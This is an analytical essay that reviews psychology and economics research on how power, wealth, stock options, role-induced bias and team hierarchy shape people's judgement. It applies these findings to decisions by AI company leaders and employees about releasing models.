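Several studies support the idea that power amplifies existing traits. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, found that power made people more likely to act in their own interest if they had a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral was less central to how they saw themselves. MacLellan describes an earlier experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) in which participants divided work between themselves and someone who was absent. Those who saw relationships as an exchange of favours gave the absent person more of the work, while those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves.

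In *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues (2024) asked 308 Greek university students to list either three positive or three negative thoughts about cheating, and then to recall a time when they either had power or lacked it. Finally, the students rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to be unfaithful to a partner.

| | After positive thoughts about cheating | After negative thoughts about cheating | Gap |
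|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled having power | 4.81 | 2.54 | 2.27 |
| Recalled lacking power | 3.93 | 3.28 | 0.65 |

Power made no difference on average, but it made people rely more on whatever they had just been thinking. The increase in the left-hand column is more convincing than the decrease in the right-hand one, which could be due to chance. A second experiment tested the behaviour of 345 online workers. They solved puzzles for money, and the researchers faked a computer failure so that each worker had to report their own score. Power again increased cheating after positive thoughts and reduced it after negative ones.

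This is amplification, but it gives little support to screening. The students' thoughts differed because the researchers had prompted them a few minutes earlier, not because the students had different characters. This suggests that a leader's surroundings may matter as much as the leader. A chief executive whose colleagues talk about safety every day might use power differently from an identical one whose colleagues talk about beating a rival.

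Culture may have a similar influence. Cai, Guinote and Kou ran four studies, with 447 people in total, on behaviour including abuse of discretion and bribe-taking. Power was linked to more corruption among people from individualist cultures or with individualist attitudes, and to less corruption among collectivists, who put more weight on the group. The reversal is striking, but the studies were fairly small. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful was more strongly linked to approach behaviour in countries such as China, where people more readily accept inequality of power. Both findings could be correct, since approach behaviour includes speaking up as well as taking bribes. But a result from Swiss students may not hold in a Chinese AI company, or vice versa.

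The experiment on honest leaders remains the main evidence against the claim that power amplifies character. If power simply did that, the gap between honest and dishonest leaders should have widened as they gained power, but Bendahan and colleagues did not detect this. Their leaders controlled real money, whereas Lamprinakos and colleagues had participants recall having power. But honesty, as measured by a questionnaire, is only one trait, and moral identity may capture something it misses.

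Giurge and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues that complicates Acton's claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely. More power made people more selfish, but the effect weakened when the other person was completely powerless, possibly because total control made people feel responsible.

Power may also just give people more to gain, without corrupting them or amplifying their existing tendencies. Leaders in the pay games may have had the same preferences all along, but only had enough to gain from acting on them once they had power. An experiment could test this by taking the power away again. Leaders whom power had changed should stay more selfish for a while, whereas leaders who had only responded to a bigger prize should return to their old behaviour immediately. Bendahan and colleagues never removed anyone's power, so their results fit either account.

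If temptation explains most of the effect, a clean record is most informative when it comes from jobs where the candidate could have gained a lot by cheating, with little chance of being caught.

### Failed replications and discredited work

Psychologists have become more cautious about this literature since about 2011, when attempts to replicate many well-known findings in their field began to fail. Many now preregister their studies, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before they collect data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gave the result they wanted.

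The recall method has held up poorly under further testing. In 2012 Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that people who had recalled a time when they had power were much better at golf putting and darts. The average person in the power group outperformed about three-quarters of the comparison group. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment twice and then tried an online tracing task, with 603 participants in all. The average person in their power groups outperformed only about 54% of the comparison group, and that difference could have been due to chance.

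The golf replications exposed a general weakness of the method, which can't show what feeling powerful does to people if recalling power doesn't make them feel powerful. In the first replication, independent readers scored the power group's essays at 5.4 out of 8 for how much power they described, compared with 1.3 for the other group's. Yet the power group reported feeling hardly more in charge during the events they described than the other group did. In a large preregistered study, Heller and Ullrich (2017) also found that recalling an episode of power did not make people feel more powerful.

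In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who held expansive "power poses" for two minutes had higher testosterone and took more risks. Other laboratories could not reproduce this, and Carney said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real. PsyPost reported on a study of 570 students in which people who held the poses said they felt more powerful, but the poses did not affect risk-taking, abstract thinking or negotiation.

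Researchers also used the poses to study honesty. In a 2013 experiment by Yap and colleagues, the experimenter promised participants $4 but handed them $8, as if by mistake. Those in an expansive posture were more likely to keep the extra money. Lamprinakos and colleagues still cited this a decade later as evidence that power increases cheating.

They also cited a 2010 paper by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky in which people who felt powerful lied more about dice rolls, and they took their questions about infidelity from another paper that Stapel co-wrote. The inquiry into Stapel's fraud reportedly cleared his work with Lammers, but that doesn't show the results are correct. Given the present state of the field, neither paper should count for much until independent researchers have replicated it.

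Meta-analyses do not fully solve these problems. If journals mostly publish successful experiments, the average of the published results will be too high, however many there are. Wei and Jiao found little sign of this bias, but their checks can miss it, especially when studies differ as much as these do.

The pay games avoid several of these weaknesses because they don't rely on memory, posture or acting. But there are few of them, and the closest to an independent replication, by Giurge and colleagues, confirmed only part of the original result. The best-supported finding is therefore only that people who can gain more by being selfish, at no risk to themselves, are selfish more often.

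### An hour in a laboratory and years in office

The leaders in these experiments were mostly about 21 years old and were put in charge at random. People who have worked their way up to running an AI company may have learned to handle power or come to believe they deserve it. The followers in the games could not complain, resign, talk to a journalist or remove their leader. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that future games should include a risk of being caught, because most real leaders consider that risk.

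Real office could have a weaker effect than the games suggest, because executives are restrained by laws, colleagues and reputation, while the students were anonymous and had no such restraints. But the effect could also be stronger. Selfish decisions rose within 15 rounds and had not clearly levelled off when the game ended, and no experiment can reproduce ten years of being surrounded by people who depend on one's approval.

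The choices in the games were also unusually clear. A leader could see that the selfish option would give them 50 more points and leave a follower with 60 fewer. An executive deciding whether to release a powerful model has no such figures, because the benefits and dangers are uncertain and experts may disagree about both. An executive who stands to gain from the release can choose the more hopeful estimate and sincerely believe it, without facing a choice that looks dishonest.

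## Wealth and judgement in experiments, lottery records and company data

Someone who decides whether to release an AI model may be rich, may have become rich only recently, and may lose money if the company delays the release. Each of these could affect the decision differently. Ruthlessness may have helped make the person rich, or getting rich may have changed them. A financial stake could also bias their judgement even if their character hasn't changed.

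### Do rich people behave worse?

Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, presented the best-known evidence that they do. All seven of their studies pointed the same way:

| How the researchers judged class | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Make, age and look of the car | Whether 274 drivers cut off other cars at a junction | 12% did, more often in higher-status cars |
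| Make, age and look of the car | Whether 152 drivers failed to stop for a pedestrian | 35% did, more often in higher-status cars |
| People's own rating | Willingness to take or benefit from things unfairly, in eight imagined situations | Higher-class people were more willing |
| Random assignment to compare oneself with people at the top or bottom of society | Sweets taken from a jar meant for children | 1.17 for those who felt higher class, 0.60 for the others |
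| People's own rating | Honesty with an imagined job candidate about a job that would soon end | Higher-class people were less honest |
| People's own rating | Overstating the total of five dice rolls for a better chance of a prize | Higher-class people overstated more |
| People's own rating | Willingness to steal or take bribes at work | Higher-class people were more willing, unless everyone had just listed the benefits of greed |

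Only the experiment with sweets assigned class at random, and it changed people's sense of their rank for a few minutes without changing how much money they had. Four of the other studies relied on people's own view of their place in society. Just 13 drivers at the pedestrian crossing had cars in the top category.

It also looks suspicious that all seven studies succeeded. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) reports a calculation by the psychologist Gregory Francis. He found that even if the effects were real, seven studies this small would all succeed only about 2% of the time, which corresponds to a 57% chance of success for each. Francis suspected that unsuccessful results had gone unpublished. Piff's team replied that such calculations are unreliable for so few studies.

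Larger replications have since failed to reproduce the original findings. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, repeated the study of the job candidate as part of a project with 33,536 participants. Higher-class people were slightly more honest in the United States and France, and more clearly so in India. In Switzerland the difference could have been due to chance. Earlier, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) repeated the study of greed and workplace conduct four times in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* and found almost no sign that thinking about greed affected the classes differently. Piff and his colleagues spotted a coding error that had reversed the direct link between class and conduct, which Balakrishnan's team later corrected.

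Some of the unflattering claims about higher-class people did hold up. Batruch and colleagues found that higher-class people in the United States, France and India scored higher on narcissism and entitlement and were less averse to financial risk. In the United States, the correlations with class were about .27 for narcissism and .25 for entitlement. So people who feel more entitled don't necessarily lie more, at least in an imaginary negotiation.

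Surveys of generosity also conflict with Piff's results. Korndörfer and colleagues analysed eight sets of survey data, mostly from Germany and the United States, some with more than 30,000 people. Higher-class people were more likely to donate to charity and to volunteer, and they gave away a larger share of their income. Earlier researchers had often reported that the poor give a larger share, partly because they left out households that gave nothing. In one set of American figures, donors in the lowest income group gave 4.3% of their income and those in the highest gave 2.1%. But poorer households are less likely to donate. If, say, 30% of the poorer households and 80% of the richer ones donated, the poorer group as a whole would give 1.3% of its income and the richer group 1.7%.

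Rich people may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, and a given sum matters less to them. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided both problems by delivering 360 envelopes to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Half went to rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half to poor ones, with about €27,000. People could see through the thin paper that each envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use. Nobody knew they were in an experiment.

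Rich households returned 81% of the envelopes and poor households 38%. Need for the cash doesn't fully explain the gap, because rich households also returned more of the envelopes with the useless card (86%, compared with 48%). Money worries did contribute, since poor households returned fewer envelopes the longer it had been since payday, while rich households did not. After adjusting for this and for the distance to a postbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 percentage points for envelopes with cards.

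That gap may have little to do with wealth itself. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports a similar experiment across a city's suburbs, in which helpfulness was associated with residents' education and occupations but not consistently with their economic resources.

Posting a letter takes about three minutes, so the Dutch experiment can't show what rich people do when honesty would cost them a fortune. Stefan Trautmann and his colleagues also point out in *Social class and unethical behavior* that people in different classes have different chances to misbehave and gain different amounts by it. Someone on a low wage may steal from a till but is in no position to mislead investors. The research gives little reason to think that rich candidates are less honest than others in everyday life, but it hardly tests the kinds of dishonesty that only powerful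 people can commit.

### What winning money changes

Experimenters can't afford to make their participants rich, so some have tried reminding them of money. In *The Psychological Consequences of Money* (2006), Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode reported that people who had just seen words or pictures about money helped others less and asked for less help themselves. This method, called money priming, has held up about as poorly as asking people to recall having power. Doug Rohrer, Harold Pashler and Christine Harris (2015) repeated four experiments in which reminders of money had seemed to shift political views, and none of the effects reappeared. A 2019 meta-analysis of 246 money priming experiments, led by Paul Lodder, found an effect on average but also signs that journals had favoured successful experiments.

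Lotteries hand out fortunes at random. The fairest comparison is between people who all bought tickets, such as winners of large and small prizes. If two people each buy one ticket and one wins $1 million while the other wins $100, only luck separates them. So if the big winners in a large group later behave differently from the small winners, the money is the likely cause. Someone who buys ten tickets has a better chance of a large prize than someone who buys one, so careful researchers also compare people who held the same number of tickets.

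Winning the lottery makes most people work a little less. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) linked Swedish lottery records to tax data and found that winners' yearly earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize. A winner of $1 million would earn about $10,000 a year less, usually by working shorter hours rather than quitting. Americans seem to respond more strongly. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) estimated that an extra $100 of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about $50.

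Winners also become more satisfied with their lives. A famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues suggested otherwise, but it included only 22 winners. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The prizes had a smaller effect on their happiness and mental health.

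Lottery winners' political views change mostly on questions that affect their own money. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) found that Americans who had won larger prizes were more hostile to inheritance taxes and somewhat more hostile to redistribution, but their broader political opinions barely differed. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2014) followed British people over time and found that winners tended to move towards the Conservative Party, even though most prizes were modest. An executive who has recently become rich might likewise change her mind about taxes on AI profits without becoming less honest.

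*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (2023) comes closest to testing honesty. Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish players' lottery prizes with their later criminal convictions. Richer people generally have fewer convictions. If money were the reason, winning a large prize should make a conviction less likely. The study found no such reduction, and its sample was large enough to rule out all but a small one. The estimated effect was a slight increase in convictions, which could easily have been due to chance. So in Sweden at least, richer people seem to have fewer convictions mostly for reasons other than their money.

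Convictions are a crude measure, because most small betrayals of trust never reach court. But these records cover real people with real fortunes over many years, and they do not support the idea that wealth alone makes people dishonest.

A lottery winner can also spend or invest the prize without worrying about what happens to the lottery company, whereas an executive who holds shares in their employer has a reason to care what other people believe about it.

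### Reading the same facts differently

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts, or what is fair, in a way that favours oneself. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied it with a mock negotiation based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both participants in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had read them. Each then privately predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for an accurate guess. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without one. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

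On average, people playing the motorcyclist predicted awards almost twice as large as people playing the driver did. The predictions were private and people were paid for accuracy, so they had no reason to bluff.

A version of the experiment published in 1995 showed when the bias arose. Among pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned it only after reading everything and making their predictions. In the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains that the experiment was designed this way because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

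The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got much weaker results in the same direction. They counted this as a successful replication, although one of their statistical analyses gave more support to there being no effect.

Experienced negotiators do something similar outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts made a fair comparison, and each tended to choose districts that suited its own case. But the unions and boards may have been stating a bargaining position, so the bias is harder to establish here than in the private predictions.

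A role can bias people's judgement even when they have no money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 American law students to act as a judge or as a lawyer for one of the sides in a mock Supreme Court argument. Afterwards he asked each of them, anonymously, who would win. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most of the students had learned their role less than 40 minutes earlier, and they gained nothing if their side won. An employee who owns no shares could therefore still lean towards her employer's view of a model's risks.

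Professionals are affected too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five difficult cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The test was weak because the client was imaginary and paid no fee. The auditors also had good reason to be strict, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

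Moore and colleagues then had other participants advise the buyer or seller of an imaginary company. The advisers gave a public valuation and later a private one, with a $3 bonus if the private figure came close to that of impartial experts. Their private valuations still favoured their own side, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public. The bonus was small, but they had no incentive to misstate their private valuations.

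Telling people about the bias seems to do little. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that negotiators who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Spamann reminded half the students in two of his classes to answer as neutral observers, and they were just as biased as the rest.

Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues tried this with 49 pairs of business students:

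| | No instruction | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

This was a small experiment, and the instructions may have hinted at what the researchers wanted. But the exercise takes very little effort. An AI company could ask the people who want to release a model to write down the best reasons against it before they see anyone else's assessment.

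### Stock options and whistleblowing

An employee stock option is a right to buy company shares at a fixed price. If that price is $80 and the shares trade at $100, using the option earns $20 per share. If bad news cuts the share price by 5%, to $95, the gain falls to $15, a drop of 25%. Employees with options can therefore have a stronger reason than ordinary shareholders to dread bad news.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies exploit this. They studied 663 American companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over misreported accounts between 1996 and 2011. They compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those at similar companies that had not faced such accusations. They also compared each company's grants while it was misreporting with its grants in other years.

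Both comparisons showed larger grants during misreporting. The trade magazine CFO reports that the options covered 2.49% of the accused companies' shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies, and Fortune (2017) reports that grants were 14% larger during periods of alleged misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that gave more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. Call and colleagues suggested that managers were giving employees a reason to keep quiet.

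Comparing a company with its own record rules out some explanations, such as that dishonest companies have always been generous with options. It can't rule out other changes that happened at the same time. A company that is short of cash may both pay its staff in options and misstate its accounts. Managers who know the company's shares are overpriced may prefer to pay staff with them. Employees at some companies may also not have blown the whistle because the misreporting was minor or because few of them knew about it.

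Sloan (2016), in a published reply to the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". One reason for doubt is that the extra options would be a very small bribe. In a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, the gap between 2.49% and 1.62% amounts to options on about $1,700 worth of shares per person. A bribe would make more sense if the extra options went mainly to people who could see the accounts, but a company-wide total can't show who received them.

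Options may also influence employees' behaviour without managers planning it. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies did more to make their profits look better when they gave ordinary employees more options. They mostly did so by changing business operations rather than accounting estimates. A company can, for example, postpone research or offer discounts to bring sales forward. Holderness and colleagues found no sign that a lack of cash or an inflated share price explained the link. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring, which suggests that outside scrutiny can offset some of the effect.

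Some researchers expect owning shares to encourage whistleblowing, because a fraud that grows for years can hurt the share price far more than one stopped early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents this argument and the opposite one, and cites a 2018 experiment by Jacob Rose and colleagues in which stock that managers were free to sell discouraged whistleblowing. People who can sell at any time can hope to do so before the fraud is discovered.

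### Executives' shares and misreported accounts

Executives have more influence over a company's accounts than ordinary employees do, and usually much larger stakes. Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia (2006) found that companies were more likely to misreport when the chief executive's options would gain more from a rise in the share price. They found no such link for ordinary shares, restricted shares, salary or bonuses.

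Unlike shares, options protect the holder against losses. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an executive can take a gamble that moves the price to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. The owner of a share gains nothing on average. The holder of an option to buy at $100 gains $50 if the gamble succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so she gains $25 on average. Misreporting is such a gamble because it raises the price if it works and may destroy the company if it doesn't.

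Other researchers have questioned whether executives' stakes increase misreporting at all. Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker (2010) matched companies whose chief executives had large equity incentives with similar companies whose chief executives had smaller ones. They found no more accounting irregularities in the first group, and some evidence of fewer. In 2013, Armstrong, Larcker and two other colleagues offered a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They found that misreporting was associated with how much an executive would gain from bigger swings in the share price. Once they accounted for that, misreporting had little relation to how much the executive would gain from a rise in the price.

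None of these researchers assigned pay at random. Boards may give options to executives who already like risk, or use them in industries where profits are easier to manipulate. Holderness and colleagues also point out that the results may not apply to junior staff. Still, the results suggest that the form of a stake matters as well as its size. A chief executive who owns shares loses money when a reckless decision lowers the share price, while one who holds options may not.

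### What a $10 million holding does

Suppose an employee holds $10 million of her company's shares and learns of a serious flaw in its product. She believes that disclosing it would cut the share price by 5%, which would cost her $500,000. The amount depends on how she holds her wealth when the news comes out:

| Her position when she discloses | Cost to her of a 5% fall |
|---|---|
| $10 million in company shares | $500,000 |
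| $2 million in company shares, $8 million in a broad fund | $100,000 |
| $2 million in company shares, $8 million in competitors that fall by 2% | $260,000 |
| Halfway through a fixed schedule of sales, with $5 million left | $250,000 |
| Schedule finished | nothing |

These figures ignore tax and assume that the broad fund doesn't fall. The third row shows why diversifying into similar companies works poorly for her. News that one AI model is dangerous could easily hurt the shares of every AI developer.

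She also has to diversify early, because once she knows about the flaw, insider trading law will generally stop her from selling until the public knows too. American rules do let sales on a fixed schedule continue if she set the dates and amounts in good faith before she learned anything important.

A schedule stops her from choosing when to sell, but she may still be able to choose when to disclose a problem. If she sells $2.5 million of shares every three months, waiting until after the next sale saves her $125,000, and waiting until after all four saves her the full $500,000. A faster schedule would shorten the period in which she has a reason to delay. It would also help if someone else controlled the timing of disclosures, or if she had to report serious problems within days.

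A large holding can also give her a reason to be honest. Suppose the share price would fall by 30% if the flaw came out without her help, because the company had hidden it. She would then lose $3 million. If she thinks the chance of this is greater than one in six, staying silent costs her more on average than speaking up. An employee who expects to sell everything within a few months has much less to fear from a later scandal. Rules that make people keep some of their shares for years therefore increase both the cost of speaking up today and the cost of a cover-up.

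If Anthropic's share price fell 5% from the $83 of its public offering, a founder's 240 million shares would lose about $1 billion in value, although most of that loss would fall on the charities to which the founders have pledged their shares. It is unknown whether the prospect of a loss affects judgement in proportion to its size. Few people would find $1 billion two thousand times as tempting as $500,000, and a new employee with a mortgage may feel a $500,000 loss more than a founder would feel a $1 billion one.

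These calculations all assume that the employee knows there is something to disclose. The bargaining experiments suggest she may sincerely decide that the flaw is minor. Selling her shares would remove one reason to think so, but she would still be on the company's side, and being on a side was enough to bias the judgement of Spamann's law students.

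## How power and unequal pay change teams

Directors and trustees decide as a group, and several teams usually work on a model before anyone decides whether to release it. But most of the experiments described so far tested people one at a time. People who become bolder when they feel powerful might make an excellent team, or they might fight over who is in charge.

### Powerful people in the same room

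In *Failure at the top* (2016), John Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson studied how power affects group work among students and executives. Students first worked in pairs to build a tower of toothpicks and sweets, with one of each pair randomly chosen to lead. The researchers then put former leaders together in groups of three, and did the same with former subordinates. Each group had to invent an organisation and plan its strategy, and the best could win $100. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the groups of former leaders were less creative, quarrelled more and found it harder to concentrate.

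Power had probably not made these students less creative as individuals. Hildreth told the American broadcaster NPR that power makes people more creative when they work alone (Vedantam, 2016).

The World Economic Forum's *Why it's hard for leaders to work together* (2016) describes a study of 158 managers from three levels of a large health-care company. They worked in small groups with others of their own rank, and each group had to agree on whom to hire as chief financial officer. Fewer than half of the most powerful groups agreed, compared with almost 90% of the least powerful. If each group had four managers, there would have been only about 13 groups per level, so the difference would be five or six groups.

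Stubborn people may also be more likely to become senior managers. But students given power at random also agreed less often in a difficult negotiation, so this selection effect can't be the whole explanation.

Failing to agree isn't always bad, since a board that argues for a long time about whether to release a model may be doing its job. But Hildreth and Anderson's analysis suggests that the powerful groups did badly because they fought over rank, lost track of the task and shared information less effectively. In *Status Conflict in Groups* (2012), Bendersky and Hays likewise found that disputes over who deserves more respect hurt a group's performance by reducing the information its members share.

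Such disputes are hard to spot because few people admit to them. In *Dysfunction and Power*, a review of research on power in teams, Greer, van Bunderen and Yu point out that someone may attack a proposal because accepting it would raise a rival's standing. To everyone else, this looks like a disagreement about the work.

Real teams show a similar pattern. Greer, Caruso and Jehn (2011), in *The bigger they are, the harder they fall*, studied two organisations and found that teams with little power outperformed teams with a lot of it. An earlier account of the same research, Greer's thesis *Team composition and conflict* (2008), gives figures for 22 teams at a Dutch telecommunications company, all on a scale from 1 to 7:

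| | 7 powerful teams | 15 other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over roles and resources | 3.78 | 2.74 |
| Personal conflict | 2.57 | 1.87 |
| Performance, rated by a supervisor | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| Performance, rated by the team | 5.00 | 5.76 |

Supervisors' ratings of the seven powerful teams varied widely, so two very bad teams could account for most of the difference. Management teams may also have had harder jobs. To address this, the researchers gave all 42 teams in the second organisation, a financial company, the same logic puzzle. Each member held clues that others lacked, so nobody could solve it alone. The 12 powerful teams again did worse, and conflict over roles and resources explained the gap. Powerful teams had less of this conflict when members agreed on how much influence each had.

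There is less support for the idea that power itself makes people secretive. *When those who know do share* (Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg, 2019) reports five experiments in which 1,305 people played either a manager or a subordinate and chose which clues to share in a treasure hunt. Three small experiments largely fitted the prediction that managers would share less, but after two larger ones there was little or no evidence for it. Asking people to solve the task "together as a group" made both managers and subordinates share more.

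These participants never met their teammates, so they had no one to compete with for rank. Both sets of results could be right if powerful people withhold information mainly from rivals. Secrecy would then be a greater danger among executives competing to succeed the chief executive than between a chief executive and junior staff.

### When hierarchy helps

Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams and found that hierarchy slightly harmed teams on average. This is despite the fact that putting one person clearly in charge might seem to prevent fights over rank. Hierarchy's correlation with performance was −.08. If hierarchy and performance both follow a bell curve, about 53% of the less hierarchical half of teams would perform better than the typical team, compared with 50% if there were no link. Hierarchy's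 correlation with a team's ability to keep working together was −.11.

Hierarchical teams did worse because they had more conflict. The meta-analysis did not support many psychologists' expectation that hierarchy would help by improving coordination. Hierarchy did more harm when team members had different skills or could move up or down in rank. Greer and colleagues also reported more harm in teams with changing membership, but that result disappeared after they corrected a coding error in one study.

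Hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous, perhaps because someone had to decide what the team was trying to do. AI research is often ambiguous, but it also brings together people with different skills, so the meta-analysis doesn't clearly predict how hierarchy would affect an AI research team.

Greer, van Bunderen and Yu describe research by Tarakci and colleagues in which unequal power helped teams when the most powerful member was competent at the task and hurt them otherwise. In a study of 46 workplace teams, Van der Vegt and colleagues found that teams with more unequal power learned more than other teams when managers gave feedback to the whole team, and less when managers gave it to individuals. Team feedback apparently encouraged powerful members to use their power to benefit the whole team.

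In *Why and how power disparity harm team performance*, Luo, Furuoka and Zuo (2025) surveyed 62 Chinese teams and found that unequal power came with more personal conflict, which hurt performance, and more debate about the work, which helped it. The harm was greater than the benefit. When members agreed on how much influence each person had, the harm shrank and the benefit grew. However, the teams rated their own performance, and people who get on well may think better of their work.

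### Silence under powerful leaders

A team can perform well for years while its members keep quiet about a rare danger. Its average performance is therefore a poor guide to whether an engineer would tell the chief executive that a model is unsafe.

An engineer who speaks up risks more than anyone else, because she alone loses a promotion if her boss takes offence, while the whole company benefits if she is right. The more control the boss has over her pay and projects, the more she risks. Approach-inhibition theory also predicts that people without power will hold back.

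In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries. Of these, 85% remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They often feared that others would see them as troublemakers. The sample was small, and the interviews can't show how many of the unspoken concerns were correct.

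A leader's behaviour can reduce this fear. James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) surveyed thousands of employees at a restaurant chain and found that people offered more suggestions to managers who seemed open to ideas, mostly because speaking up felt safer. The link was strongest among the best-performing employees. People who already speak up may also see their managers as more open, so a survey can't establish how much of the difference the managers' openness caused.

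Concentrated power can also turn open disagreement into private manoeuvring. Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jay Bourgeois (1988) studied the top teams of eight microcomputer companies and found more politics and worse performance where power was less equal. The sample is small, but fast-growing technology firms resemble AI companies more than restaurants do.

The best-known experiments on this subject, by Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), deserve no weight until independent researchers repeat them. They reported that leaders who felt powerful talked more and that their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. The investigation concerned other papers, so it doesn't show that these results are false. For now, the case that powerful leaders silence people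 has to rest on interviews, surveys and case studies, which are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

### Unequal pay among colleagues

Pay differences within a team can cause resentment even if nobody has power over anyone else. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, tested this in a month-long experiment with Indian manufacturing workers. In some randomly chosen production units, all workers earned the same daily wage. In others, workers who had been more productive at the start earned more than their colleagues. Every worker's daily wage was flat, so producing more on a given day did not raise anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare workers who earned the same wage but differed in what their colleagues earned.

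When workers could not easily see how much their colleagues produced, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations, which would put an average worker below about two-thirds of those in equally paid units. Attendance fell by 18 percentage points, although workers lost a day's wage by staying home. They also cooperated less well, even when cooperation was in their own interest.

Unequal pay had no detectable effect on output, attendance or cooperation when workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. So people seem to object more to pay differences they can't see a reason for than to unequal pay itself.

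That condition is hard to meet in research. Two workers making the same product can count each other's output, but a researcher may spend two years on an idea before anyone knows whether it works. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay removes one source of pay differences that can't be explained, since two people in the same job can't earn different salaries just because one bargained harder.

Studies have linked unequal executive pay to both better and worse company performance. Greer, van Bunderen and Yu cite a study of 209 top management teams in which companies with more unequal executive pay earned higher returns on assets. But a study of 67 American companies by Siegel and Hambrick found that unequal pay went with worse performance in technology-intensive businesses, apparently because executives there had to exchange more information. The second result is more relevant to an AI company,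 though neither study assigned pay at random.

The effect of unequal pay also depends on who earns more. *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2022) describes an experiment with 2,060 employees of a large company in Southeast Asia. Employees often misjudged their colleagues' pay and misjudged their managers' pay even more. On average, they worked harder after learning that their managers earned more than they had thought, but less hard after learning the same about their peers.

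Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggest that career prospects explain part of this. An employee who learns that managers are very well paid has a stronger reason to seek promotion. Learning that a peer earns more provides no such incentive, and the difference may seem unfair.

### What happens to inventors when a company goes public

A public offering can make early employees rich within months while exposing the company to new shareholders. The effects of the offering itself are hard to isolate because companies choose when to go public. If many do so just after a breakthrough, their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private.

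Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by comparing American companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. The two groups had seemed similar beforehand. The companies that withdrew might still have had hidden problems, so he also used movements in the Nasdaq share index in the few weeks after each filing. A fall in the index over those weeks makes a company more likely to withdraw but should have little direct effect on the quality of its research years later.

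Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies complete their offerings when the market holds up and 70% when it falls. If the companies that filed in the better market later produce patents of 8% lower quality on average, the extra 20% of companies that went public must account for the whole drop, which implies a fall of 40% for each of them.

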